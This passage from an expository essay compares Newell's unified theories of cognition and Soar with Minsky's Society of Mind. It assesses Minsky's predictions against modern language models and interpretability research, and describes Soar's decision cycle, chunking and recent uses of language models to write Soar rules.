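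In the memoir, Simon also observed that each unified theory grew up around one core activity and then spread to others. Soar began with problem solving, Anderson's theory with semantic memory (memory for facts and meanings), and connectionist models with concept learning. The difference between Simon and Newell is therefore smaller than it looks, since a unified theory may begin as a narrow one that its builders keep extending. Simon (1996) praised Newell's book in *The Sciences of the Artificial* as "a powerful agenda". Narrow programs meet Newell's demand for complete models, but not his demand that the models agree with one another, unless somebody checks that they do, which becomes harder with each new program.

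Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, raised the more damaging objection that psychology had tried grand theories before. In the 1930s Clark Hull and Edward Tolman each offered a general account of learning, based largely on rats in mazes. Tolman's group found that rats left to wander in a maze without food would run it almost perfectly once food appeared, so they seemed to have learned without any reward. This "latent learning" is one of the 24 oppositions on Newell's own list. Hull later revised his theory so that the size of a reward affected how hard the animal tried rather than how much it learned. Each school could accommodate the other's results in this way, and the dispute faded without a winner. Cooper and Shallice argued that Newell had not shown how unified theories would avoid the same outcome.

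They also raised a newer problem, which they called irrelevant specification. A program will not run until someone has decided every detail, including many that the theory leaves open, such as the order in which the machine stores items in a list. If the program then matches human data, or fails to, one of those details may be the reason. This is a drawback of Newell's first remedy, because complete models contain the most arbitrary decisions. Cooper and Shallice thought a unified theory was still possible, given rigorous testing and careful method. But they called Soar an impressive body of research with insecure foundations, too loosely specified as a theory and unable to withstand close empirical scrutiny as a unified one.

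Newell had expected this kind of trouble and answered it with the ideas of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that when a large theory first makes a wrong prediction, scientists keep its central core and adjust the assumptions around it. The right test, on his account, is whether the adjustments lead to new discoveries or only explain away failures. Newell argued that an architecture should develop in the same way. But this defense works only if an architecture's builders say what the core is and keep track of the adjustments. Cooper (2007), in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, found that Soar had followed Lakatos's principles only loosely.

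The argument from counting also has a loophole. In practice, a researcher who models an experiment in Soar or a similar system writes a new set of rules for that task. The memory and the learning mechanism stay fixed, but the modeler chooses the method, which is much the same freedom that Newell had criticized in Atkinson and Shiffrin. His third remedy would remove that freedom by having the program read the instructions and work out its own method. At the anniversary symposium that Gunzelmann organized, the cognitive scientist Dario Salvucci noted that researchers had worked mostly on the first two remedies and much less on the third. Gunzelmann complained that people were using unified theories to explain isolated effects, and that the models left out hunger, fatigue and anger. Another speaker, Marieke van Vugt, was struck by how few researchers had adopted such theories at all.

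Some critics doubted that the mind has a single set of mechanisms. Newell treated every kind of thinking as a search through a problem space, a set of possible situations and the moves that lead from one to another. Suppes (1992), in *Problem Spaces, Language and Connectionism*, suggested that the mind might instead consist of many distinct modules, only a few of which work by search, and offered language learning as a likely exception. Newell, who had allowed for parts and modules in the book, replied that they still have to work together to produce behavior, and that a theory has to explain what each part does and why it exists. His reply gives a good reason to study the whole mind, but it does not show that all the parts run on the same principles.

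## Minsky's case for many representations in one system

Minsky did not think that all the parts of the mind run on the same principles. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, published the same year as Newell's book, wrote that the limits of machine intelligence "stem largely from seeking 'unified theories'", or from patching up tidy ideas that had too little in them. He was mostly criticizing logicians and network enthusiasts, and his short reference list includes nothing by Newell. He argued from what the programs of the time could and could not do, and from a theory of the mind he had been developing since the 1970s, and reported no experiments.

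### Two kinds of rigidity

Minsky thought that symbolic programs broke down on exceptions. When no rule matches a situation exactly, the programmer adds one. This usually works well at first, but as the rules accumulate, they interact in ways nobody planned. Logic was worse, in his view, because it cannot use approximate matches. Outside mathematics, he wrote, people should read "for all X" as the much weaker claim that the statement will probably be useful for certain goals in the current context.

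One of his examples uses four statements, A, B, C and D. In standard logical notation, "at least one is true" becomes four letters joined by "or", "at least two are true" becomes six pairs joined by "or", and "at least three are true" becomes four triples joined by "or". The three claims are closely related, but a program that compares formulas by counting shared terms will find no similarity. Rewriting them as S(1), S(2) and S(3) makes the resemblance obvious. The representation determines which things look alike to a program, and so which past experience it will apply to a new problem.

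Connectionists had the opposite fault of building in as little structure as possible, hoping for a machine that could learn anything equally well. But Minsky pointed out that even a seemingly neutral network treats some inputs as similar and others as different, so its designers have unknowingly made an assumption about similarity. No single measure of similarity is right for every purpose. Two armchairs of the same shape are equally good for sitting in, but one may be much harder to carry upstairs.

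Minsky suspected that few people had combined the two approaches because both camps were copying physics, where the best theory explains the most with the fewest assumptions. He thought biology was the better model, because evolution had built the brain out of thousands of specialized subsystems over hundreds of millions of years. His argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because evolution adds to what is already there and could have produced a patchwork brain even if intelligence does not require one. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, also has a broadly similar layered structure throughout, which some neuroscientists take as a sign that its regions share a common method.

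### Where Minsky and Newell parted

Newell and Minsky both wanted an account of the whole mind, and both complained that psychologists neglected the processes that decide what to do next. They disagreed about how many kinds of mechanism the account should contain. Newell's theory uses one memory of production rules and one way of choosing the next step for chess, arithmetic and conversation, and only the knowledge changes. Minsky wanted several ways of storing knowledge, each with procedures to suit it, and further machinery to manage them. He argued that a mind that relied on one scheme for everything could not recover when that scheme failed.

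Newell's checkerboard puzzle shows how hard it is to decide between his view and Minsky's by observation. Somebody tries to cover the board with dominoes, gets stuck, and then thinks of counting the squares of each color. Newell could describe this as one architecture applying different knowledge, and Minsky could describe it as a switch from one kind of machinery to another. Both descriptions fit, so evidence to decide between them would have to come from finer detail, such as timing or the effects of brain damage.

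Minsky had objected to economy of mechanism well before 1990. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) said that psychologists expected too much of a few basic mechanisms and that parsimony was "still inappropriate at this stage". He argued that the brain had room for far more machinery than anyone was prepared to propose, so researchers should first find something that worked. This is sensible advice for an engineer but dangerous for a psychologist, because a theorist who may add mechanisms freely can add one for every awkward result. Newell wanted to remove that freedom. He also had running programs whose predictions could fail, while Minsky never turned his theory as a whole into a working program.

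### Frames, agencies and K-lines

The 1974 memo introduced frames. A frame is a data structure for a familiar kind of situation, such as a living room or a child's birthday party. Its top level holds whatever is always true of such situations. The lower levels have slots for particular facts, and each slot can have a condition, for example that only a person may fill it. The slots start out with default values. Someone who hears about a birthday party assumes there will be a cake, but easily drops the assumption on learning otherwise.

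When a program meets a new situation, it picks a frame on partial evidence, checks whether the frame fits, and then looks for the facts that the defaults cannot supply. Minsky's example was a person looking at a cube, with face A on the left and face B on the right. When the viewer steps to the right, A disappears, B becomes the left face, and a new face, C, comes into view. A program that analyzed each view from scratch would lose A and have to work out B again. A program with linked frames moves B to the left-hand slot of a second frame, keeps A in a slot for hidden faces, and only has to analyze C. If the viewer steps back, the program can restore the first frame without any new perception. If the facts don't fit a slot, a note attached to it can name another frame to try, such as one for a box lying on its side.

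Minsky apologized in the memo for writing as if it were obvious how values attach to slots, when it was not. He also said he was "pretending to have a unified, coherent theory", which seems odd next to the 1990 essay.

Frames are one way of storing knowledge, and Minsky was still working with Papert on an account of the system that would hold many. *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (Minsky, 1977) describes the mind as a society of communicating "agents", each very simple. Minsky gave the full version in *The Society of Mind* (1986), a book of 270 short essays. Its best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder calls on See, Grasp, Place and Release at the right moments. Builder cannot see or grasp anything itself, and the other agents have no representation of a tower. Minsky calls a group of agents that does a job together an agency.

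The mind needs some way to record which agents worked well together, and Minsky proposed that it uses K-lines (the K stands for knowledge). When somebody solves a problem, the mind attaches a K-line to the agents that were active at the time, and reactivating it later puts the mind partly back into that state. The book borrows an analogy from Kenneth Haase, a student at MIT. If you smear your hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle, every tool you use will end up with red marks, and next time you can take out all the red tools at once.

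Agencies with different internal codes cannot interpret one another's workings, so in Minsky's scheme they mostly use one another's results. Other agencies act as managers, using only summaries of their subordinates' activity because the details would overwhelm them. When two rules or agencies conflict, Minsky advised that managers set both aside rather than compromise, and turn to an independent source, such as a record of which method worked in similar cases. He guessed that in people control is shared among a long-range planner resembling Freud's superego, a supervisor that reasons semi-formally and in words, and a censor with a large store of past failures. He labeled these ideas as conjectures. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) reviews the theory's history and mechanisms. Its epigraph is Minsky's line about the brain's thousands of specialized subsystems, a fair choice because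 the rest of the theory follows from that idea.

### "Mary gave Jack the book"

Minsky thought that a person who hears this sentence unconsciously starts several kinds of mental activity at once. The person pictures the scene, gets a sense of the postures and touch involved, represents the usual sequence of events in giving, and keeps track of who plays which role. The person also represents Mary's and Jack's social motives, fills in default assumptions about them and the book, and forms expectations about what came before and what will come next.

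Suppose the next sentence is "She needs it back on Friday." The usual script for giving no longer fits, because it includes a change of owner. The picture, the postures, the roles and most of the assumptions about motives still fit, so the listener can replace the giving script with the one for lending and keep the rest. A system with only one representation would have no others to use when that one stopped fitting.

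Minsky proposed several devices to coordinate the agencies. MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of teaching slides on the book, gives the example of an apple "polyneme", a signal that evokes a color in one agency, a shape in another and a taste in a third. "Micronemes" supply background context. "Pronomes" are temporary K-lines that serve as short-term memory for roles, with one holding the giver and another the receiver. They are Minsky's answer to the problem of variable binding. "Paranomes" operate on the same role in several agencies at once. If the listener learns that Jack was the giver, a paranome would change the picture, the script and the social story together. Nobody has found these devices in the brain, and Minsky said only that they gave the flavor of a theory too long to summarize.

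### How the predictions about networks fared

Most of Minsky's claims in the essay were about networks he called homogeneous, meaning they had little built-in structure and little short-term memory. Language models fit that description only partly. Nearly all their layers have the same design, but a model also keeps the lists of numbers it has computed for earlier pieces of text, and in each layer a mechanism called attention determines how much each of those pieces influences the current one. The shares add up to one, so a larger share for one piece leaves less for the others. Most of the networks Minsky was criticizing had nothing comparable.

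Minsky and Papert argued in 1988 that distributed representations work against parallel processing. Two unrelated jobs in one network need separate parts of it, or they will interfere with each other. If each job then splits into two, each piece gets at most a quarter of the network, and further splitting eventually leaves the pieces with too little. Minsky concluded that, beyond simple association, uniform networks could hardly do more than one thing at a time.

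The best evidence on this comes from inside Anthropic's Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word. For each word, they calculated how a small change to the model's internal numbers would affect the chance of that word appearing, now or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but it struggled with complicated reasoning. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), nobody designed this small workspace, which emerged in training.

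This fits Minsky's claim fairly well, since a great deal goes on in parallel but deliberate reasoning goes through a narrow channel. The channel can hold more than one concern. When the researchers asked Claude to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted aloud while patterns for "thoughts" and "consciousness" were active, though counting to five is an easy task. The method also detects only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it may underestimate what the model is holding. The channel could also be narrow for some reason other than Minsky's. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain in which conscious thought also has a small capacity. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, describes several rounds of exchanges with the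 Anthropic team, which revised its report partly in response. Minsky thought that people can do so little thinking in parallel because their brains are "still mostly connectionist", so he would probably have accepted the comparison with the brain.

To work out 3 + 4 × (2 + 5), a machine has to put aside "3 +" and "4 ×" while it adds 2 and 5. If the same units do every step, the inner sum will overwrite the unfinished outer one unless the machine has saved it. Minsky said that uniform networks could not do this kind of recursion without adequate memory, and that enough short-term memory would easily fix the problem. A language model can use its own text as that memory. It writes that 2 + 5 is 7, then that 4 × 7 is 28, then that 3 + 28 is 31, reading back each result as needed. Writing out its steps also lets it try one approach to a problem, give up and return to the start, which Minsky listed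 as another difficulty for networks with poor memories.

Minsky was right about what was missing and about the remedy. If the model writes nothing down, it has to fit the whole calculation into a fixed number of layers, so it must fail when the nesting is deep enough. That limit has been moving, however. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

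**Embedded structure.** A network that detects red, green, square and circle cannot tell a red square beside a green circle from a green square beside a red circle unless it also tracks which features go together. For this reason, Minsky did not expect networks to be generally able to parse the nested phrases of a sentence. He suggested making the recognizers compete for each feature, an idea that attention loosely resembles. Language models now write long programs with nested brackets, which would not run if the nesting were wrong. Minsky's forecast was therefore wrong, though he could fairly reply that he had asked for extra machinery and that engineers had added some.

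Minsky wrote that a trained network can do only what it has learned to do, and that giving it a different job would in general mean changing all its weights. This was his clearest mistake. A user can ask a language model to translate a letter and then to check it for legal errors, and its weights don't change between the two requests. Its training covered so many tasks that instructions can determine which one it does, roughly as a program determines what a computer does.

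Minsky was still pessimistic about connectionist networks sixteen years later. In a passage from *The Emotion Machine* (2006), quoted by the blogger Kerr (2008), he accepted that many low-level processes in the brain must use them. But he observed that no learning machine had developed higher-level, reflective ways of thinking, and suspected that this was mainly because they represented knowledge as numbers. Current models also represent knowledge as numbers, yet they check and correct their own reasoning. In the counting example, Gurnee and colleagues found patterns for "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In another test, the word "damn" surfaced when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have.

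### The problem of opacity

Minsky called opacity the most serious limitation of neural networks. What a network has learned is spread over its weights, and nothing outside the network can get at it. He suspected the problem was so hard that even human brains had never solved it. Instead, some parts of the brain learn to model others, mostly by observing their behavior, "as though they were like miniature scientists". These models need only be useful. He thought a complete model would be pointless because it would merely duplicate the original.

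Researchers have since spent years trying to do better. The introduction to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic publishes its research on the insides of models, says that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The company's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into meaningful components and describing how these interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey, writing for the team, announced that its priorities had shifted toward work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but turning internal activity into readable text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this method, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, which Nanda,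 Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Minsky's view of opacity has held up well, and the methods that work look a lot like his miniature scientists. One project on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* trained language models to answer questions in ordinary language about their own internal activity. This gives one learned system a rough, usable model of another that may be wrong in places.

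*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses some contrary evidence from the company Goodfire's work on the individual units of language models. Goodfire found that switching off the weakest 92 percent of unit activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent, and that most units had a single describable role. If that is true of the largest models, their knowledge is less thoroughly spread across units than Minsky assumed. But testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs. Knowing what individual units do also falls far short of explaining how thousands of them produce an answer.

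### Scale, and the one huge network

Minsky's other conclusion from opacity has fared much worse. He argued that a system that cannot turn its knowledge into clear, separate concepts cannot work out which part was responsible for a success, so its learning will slow down and it will fail on larger problems. He made an exception for networks with some opposing mechanism that favors simple, localized knowledge. He also admitted that, for all anyone knew, the scale at which networks fail might be "quite large enough for our purposes".

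Those two hedges make the claim almost impossible to refute. Networks have kept improving as they grew, but Minsky named no size at which they should fail. Training may also have produced the opposing mechanism on its own. Goodfire's results suggest this, as do the patterns that Gurnee and colleagues found, each of which corresponds to one word. Still, anyone who had taken the essay as practical advice would have wrongly bet against large uniform networks.

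Minsky considered the possibility of one huge network that learns everything by itself. He wrote that evolution proved this possible in principle, but only through a search that took a billion years and octillions of lives. He expected engineers to assemble minds from libraries of ready-made parts, deciding what each part should learn and which parts should reward which. Language models are much closer to the huge network than to an assembly of this kind. They did not need a billion years of search, partly because their training text already contains the results of a great deal of human thinking.

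Many current models send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. Unlike the society of specialists Minsky had in mind, these sub-networks share one design and store what they learn in the same numerical form, so if that form is bad for a problem, they are all bad for it. A language model that passes a calculation to an ordinary computer program is closer to what Minsky wanted, because the program represents the problem differently and can succeed where the network fails.

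## Soar: problem solving and learning with rules

Unlike Minsky, Newell designed Soar, his example of a unified theory, with a single memory of rules and, originally, a single way of learning. He began it in the early 1980s. According to *In Pursuit of Mind*, it grew out of a tool he wanted for an introductory AI course and was first called SOR, for state, operator and result. Soar still solves a problem by applying operators to a state to get a result.

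### States, operators and the decision cycle

Soar searches problem spaces, in which each situation is called a state and each move an operator. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of arithmetic, where the states are integers and the operators include adding two digits, subtracting two digits and carrying. Solving 113 − 67 means applying operators until the state contains the answer. Soar keeps the state in working memory, along with its goals, what it perceives and any intermediate results.

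In an ordinary production system, the machine finds the rules that match working memory, picks one and carries it out, so choosing a rule is the same as choosing an action. Soar splits the job up. Some rules propose operators, some compare the operators proposed, and others carry out the one selected. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a cycle of five phases, which Soar repeats for as long as it runs:

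1. **Input.** Soar adds new information from its senses and its other memories to working memory.
2. **Propose.** Every rule that matches fires, all in parallel. Some rules add useful descriptions, for example that an object is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators or state preferences between them: A is better than B, C is the best possible, D is out. The phase ends when no more rules match.
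3. **Select.** A fixed procedure goes through the preferences and picks one operator.
4. **Apply.** The rules for that operator change working memory or create a command, such as "move forward".
5. **Output.** Soar sends any commands to the motor system or to its other modules.

A proposal lasts only while the conditions that produced it hold. If a robot's rules propose moving forward and somebody steps in front of it, the proposal disappears. Changes that an operator makes stay until another operator undoes them.

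Any number of rules can fire at once, but Soar selects only one operator at a time. This fits Newell's argument from the speed of neurons.

### Two jugs and a well

Laird's sample program *water-jug* (2005) uses a puzzle that has become Soar's standard teaching example. Given a well and two unmarked jugs, one holding five gallons and the other three, the task is to end up with exactly one gallon in the smaller jug. The three operators fill a jug, empty it, or pour one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. From two empty jugs, these moves can reach only 16 states, and the shortest solution takes four moves.

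| Large jug | Small jug | Legal moves, which the rules propose | Move on the shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fill large; fill small | fill small |
| 0 | 3 | fill large; empty small; pour small into large | pour small into large |
| 3 | 0 | fill large; fill small; empty large; pour large into small | fill small |
| 3 | 3 | fill large; empty large; empty small; pour small into large | pour small into large |
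| 5 | 1 | goal reached | |

Suppose Soar already has a preference rule for filling the small jug at the start. In the first cycle, the input is two empty jugs and the goal. The proposal rule for filling requires a jug with room in it, so it fires once for each jug. The preference rule marks filling the small jug as best, and the fixed procedure selects it. The application rule then changes the small jug's contents from 0 to 3 and its remaining room from 3 to 0. Soar outputs nothing, because the jugs exist only in working memory.

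A new Soar program may have rules that propose legal moves but none for choosing between them. If it proposes two operators, the selection procedure cannot break the tie, and Soar reaches an impasse. An impasse also arises when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has selected an operator but has no rule to carry it out. For instance, a robot told to fetch something may have a "fetch" operator but rules only for going, gripping and lifting.

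### From an impasse to a learned rule

Whenever Soar reaches an impasse, it opens a substate, a new state linked to the stuck one, and runs the same decision cycle there to find whatever was missing. The substate can use all of Soar's abilities and can reach impasses of its own, so substates can form a stack. If the world changes so that the original decision becomes possible, Soar discards all the substates stacked above it. In Laird's example, an agent is deciding which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one.

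Soar's *Part V*, the planning lesson in the official tutorial, shows what happens with the jugs. In the substate, Soar proposes one evaluation for each tied operator and picks one to start with. If it starts with filling the small jug, it copies the state and fills the small jug in the copy. The result is not the goal, so Soar continues from there, meets a three-way tie, opens another substate, and so on. The lesson adds a rule that counts returning to a state already in the stack as a failure, which stops the search from going in circles.

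Suppose the search has reached three gallons in each jug. Emptying either jug returns to a state the search has already visited, so both moves fail. Filling the large jug gives a new state that would need more searching. Pouring the small jug into the large one moves two gallons and leaves one behind. That is the goal, so Soar marks pouring as the best operator. This resolves the tie, so Soar need not evaluate the other moves.

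Soar now builds a rule from what it just did. The result, "pouring is best", becomes the THEN part. To find the IF part, Soar works backward through the rules that fired. Pouring was best because the copy ended with one gallon in the small jug, which matched the goal. There was one gallon because the small jug held three and the large jug had room for two. The goal, the contents and the room were all facts about the stuck state, so they become conditions. The copy and its success mark existed only in the substate, so they drop out. The learned rule comes out roughly as:

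*IF the goal is one gallon in the three-gallon jug, and both jugs hold three gallons, and pouring the small jug into the large one is a proposed operator, THEN that operator is best.*

Soar learns similar rules as it resolves the earlier ties, so on a second attempt it makes four decisions with no impasse. With learning off, it loses each result when the substate closes and has to find the solution again at every level. The rules it learns depend on the state of the jugs rather than recording a list of moves. The rule above fires whenever both jugs hold three gallons, however they got that way, so it would also help with a problem that started there.

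Soar can learn an overly general rule when the reasoning behind it omits a relevant condition. In the tutorial's other puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. With two of each on the right bank, sending one missionary across alone is a mistake, because it leaves one missionary with two cannibals. From this Soar learned to reject any move that takes one missionary across, including the safe move of one missionary with one cannibal. The rule for moving people did not check who else was in the boat, so Soar found no such condition when it worked backward through its reasoning. As a result, it could get stuck partway through the puzzle. Adding the check to the rule for moving people fixed the problem.

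The rule of thumb of preferring states with more people on the far bank made Soar much faster without learning. With learning on, it made Soar worse, because the learned rules preserved its mistakes. Laird reports that a newer version of the learning method guarantees rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but that would not help with a bad rule of thumb, because the reasoning itself is wrong.

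### Practice curves and response times

The idea of learned rules came from psychology. People get faster at almost any task with practice, but each further trial helps less, in a regular pattern called the power law of practice. The time for trial *N* is *T* = *B* × *N*^(−*a*), where *B* is the time for the first trial and *a* is a constant for the task. The graph of *T* against *N* is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If *a* is 0.3, the time halves between trial 1 and trial 10, and halves again by trial 100. Newell and Rosenbloom found such curves across a wide range of tasks and inferred that a single learning mechanism produced them all.

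Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, proposed that people store the patterns they meet and build bigger patterns out of smaller ones, and that handling one big pattern takes less time than handling its parts. They tested this on an experiment by Robert Seibel, in which a person faces ten lights and presses the buttons under whichever ones are on. There are 1,023 combinations, excluding the one with every light off. A particular setting of two lights comes up in about one trial in four, but a particular setting of all ten comes up in only one in 1,023. Small patterns are therefore useful often and large ones rarely, which is why improvement slows down.

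Seibel's data covered 76,725 trials, or 75 passes through every combination. The model was a production system called Xaps2, a forerunner of Soar. It was so slow that the complete version ran only nine trials with five lights, so Rosenbloom and Newell wrote a faster program that kept track of which patterns the model would have learned. The program counted 13 cycles for each trial and 31 more for each pattern used, so a trial that used four patterns took 137 cycles and one that used two took 75. Over 72,633 simulated trials, the curve was again nearly straight on logarithmic scales.

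This is decent evidence for the shape of the curve but weak evidence for anything else. The model would have mastered the whole task in three or four passes if it had learned at every opportunity, so Rosenbloom and Newell set the pace themselves by letting it learn only one time in a hundred. The power law also fits less closely than it first appeared to. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed a simple assembly task over a long period and found non-random slumps and breakthroughs around the curve. One slump came from a mismatch between the worker's skill and the surroundings, which a theory about the worker's internal rules would miss.

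Soar generalized the idea. Xaps2 combined patterns in one task, whereas Soar turns the processing in any substate into a rule. This gives it a natural account of practice, in which a beginner works through substates and an expert recognizes what to do.

The timing follows from Newell's bands, which put a decision at about 100 milliseconds. With time added for perceiving and moving, a response that needs one decision should take around 270 milliseconds, which is about right for pressing a button when a light comes on. But the bands give only orders of magnitude. Laird puts the decision time needed for acting in real time at about 50 milliseconds, which would halve the predicted time of anything that takes many decisions, and predictions that can vary by a factor of two will fit many experiments.

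For the 1987 lectures, Newell and a student, Olin Shivers, reexamined records of people thinking aloud while solving puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Soar matched those people more closely than Newell's earlier program, the General Problem Solver. Even so, Laird and Rosenbloom called Soar "in many ways a weak vessel" for Newell's case, since it could hardly interact with the world and most of the psychological models were unfinished. Soar's emphasis has since moved further from psychology. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes Soar's main aim as building general AI agents, whereas the aim of ACT-R, John Anderson's architecture, is to model people.

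### What later versions added

The original Soar kept all its knowledge in rules. Laird illustrates the current version with a request to imagine the word WOW, turn it upside down, and say when you last saw that person's sister. An agent written by James Boggs sends the word to an imagery module, which rotates the picture and recognizes MOM. Rules then look up "mother" and "sister of" in semantic memory, which holds general facts, and identify the aunt. Finally, they search episodic memory, which stores the agent's past experiences, for the latest occasion involving her.

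To retrieve a fact from semantic memory, rules put a partial description in working memory, such as "a room with a trash can", and Soar returns the fact that fits best. When several fit, it favors those it has used recently or often, and those linked to what is currently in working memory. Somebody in a canoe who hears "bank" will therefore tend to think of the side of a river. This scheme comes from ACT-R. Soar does not yet store facts in semantic memory automatically, so the agent has to do so deliberately or start with a ready-made collection.

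Soar stores episodic memories automatically by saving a snapshot of working memory at the end of every decision. The agent can later find a snapshot by cue and replay what came next. The imagery module keeps two- or three-dimensional pictures separately from the symbols. If a robot's arm blocks its camera's view of a block, the robot can use the module's three-dimensional layout to work out that the block is still there.

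Reinforcement learning lets Soar learn from success and failure. Some rules assign an operator a number, the expected reward for choosing it. After each choice, Soar moves the number toward the value of the actual outcome. For example, if the expected reward was 4, the outcome was worth 6 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new number is 4.2. Soar uses these numbers only when the ordinary preferences leave the choice open, so a designer can forbid collisions from the start and let the robot learn the quickest approach to an object. However, Soar does not build learned rules from substates in which numbers decided the choice, because the same reasoning might come out differently next time.

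Soar is now a hybrid system, with several memories and several ways of learning. It has partly moved from Newell's uniform mechanisms towards Minsky's view, although one decision cycle still runs everything. The additions have produced some of the closest matches to human data. In a word puzzle called the Remote Associates Test, people look for a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "swiss", "cake" and "cottage". Jule Schatz gave Soar large collections of word associations and had it search them through semantic memory. The best of several versions accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how hard people found the different puzzles. Because this is the result for the best version, it probably overstates the theory's fit a little.

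### Hand-written knowledge and expensive rules

People still have to supply most of what a Soar agent knows. The largest Soar program, TacAir-Soar, flew simulated US military aircraft in training exercises and had more than 8,000 rules. An agent called Rosie improves on this by taking instruction in restricted English, and has learned over 60 games and puzzles that way, including tic-tac-toe and Sudoku. But Laird writes that Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance and cannot form new abstract concepts by itself. After 40 years of work on Soar, he thinks it most lacks the ability to develop into a capable agent from the architecture and some innate knowledge.

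Learning more rules could also slow the system down. To decide whether a rule applies, Soar must find every way its conditions can match working memory. Suppose an agent planning a route learns a rule that applies when a road leads from its current place to a second, another from there to a third, and another from there to the goal. If every place has five roads, Soar may have to check up to 125 routes. The search that once took deliberate steps now happens during matching, possibly on every cycle. Matching also gets much slower as working memory fills up, which is why Soar keeps its facts in a separate memory.

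Newell's group worked on this problem for most of his last ten years, using better matching algorithms and parallel computers. Robert Doorenbos built a message-handling system in Soar that had learned over 10,000 rules when he reported on it in 1992, and 113,000 by the time Laird and Rosenbloom wrote their survey that year. In some applications, matching did not slow down even with tens of thousands of rules. Laird says that Soar now holds millions of items in its long-term memories and still responds in real time. So the problem is manageable, but how severe it is depends on the form of the particular rules and can't be predicted from their number alone.

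### Suppes's objection

The philosopher Patrick Suppes had suggested that the mind consists of separate modules, and Newell had answered him. Suppes also thought that the idea of a problem space explained very little. A language with enough set theory can describe any structure, so describing something in set theory tells us nothing about it. Suppes imagined physicists announcing a "particle-space hypothesis" that every physical problem is about particles. They would make progress only with specific assumptions about what the particles do.

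Soar leaves the choice of problem space to the modeler, and the jugs show how much freedom this allows. In Laird's version, a state is the amount of water in each jug. But a person who likes arithmetic might notice that two fillings of the small jug make six gallons, and that taking away one large jugful leaves one. That person is searching a different space, in which each state is a number of fillings and the operators add or subtract three or five. The two searches take different numbers of steps and make different mistakes likely, so they predict different solution times and errors.

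Soar makes testable claims because it adds a decision cycle and a learning mechanism to problem spaces. Once the modeler has fixed the states and operators, these mechanisms lead to predictions that can be wrong, such as which steps become automatic with practice. The problem space itself is therefore a notation, and the explanation comes from the constraints that the mechanisms impose.

Suppes also complained that psychologists had by then published over 10,000 articles with data on how people acquire language, and Newell's book dealt with none of them in detail. He objected that most of the features Newell listed as fitting human cognition, such as pursuing goals and being easy to interrupt, also fit animals without language. He added that the book contained little about probability, though perception, planning and action all involve uncertainty. Soar's later numbers for expected reward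 and for ease of recall partly address this last complaint. Language has remained a weakness, and the best Soar agents understand only restricted English.

### Getting the missing rules from language models

Language models have the broad knowledge and fluent English that Soar lacks, so researchers have tried using them to fill those gaps. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write Soar rules from a plain-English description of a jug problem. Soar ran the rules, and the language model read the record of the run and suggested corrections for the next attempt. The model also received the best rules so far as examples. The test had 100 jug problems, 20 of them with three jugs, and a run failed if it passed 500,000 decision cycles without a solution. The shortest solutions averaged about 8 cycles.

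| Source of the rules | Problems solved | Average cycles when solved |
|---|---|---|
| People, basic rules only | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, given one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| Full method with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 14 |
| Full method with Qwen-Max | 91% | 16 |

The feedback clearly helped, since a smaller model with it easily beat a larger one without it, and removing the critic lowered performance by 23 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max both failed on every problem when they had no example to copy.

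The comparison with human work is much less impressive than it looks, because Yuan and colleagues describe the hand-written rules as basic and not optimized. Soar took thousands of cycles on a puzzle with very few states, which means it was mostly wandering. The tutorial includes Soar's own remedy, look-ahead search with learned rules, but they did not include it in the comparison. They also gave the language models the hand-written rules as a starting example. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can improve a working Soar program through trial and error, but not that it improves it more than Soar's own learning would.

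*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, inside Soar's cycle to recommend films and local businesses. The language model writes about 500 initial rules. At an impasse, Soar sends it a description of the situation and requests a decision with reasons. A converter turns the reasons into conditions and the decision into an action, and Soar stores the result as a rule. On a collection of about a million film ratings, the system's top ten suggestions included the film a person later chose 31.2 percent of the time, compared with 29.0 percent for the language model alone and 5.1 percent for Soar alone. The system also beat the language model by about two percentage points on Amazon film reviews and on Yelp. Performance fell nearly to the language model's own level when rule learning was removed. Rule learning also meant that the system consulted the language model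 less often as it gained experience.

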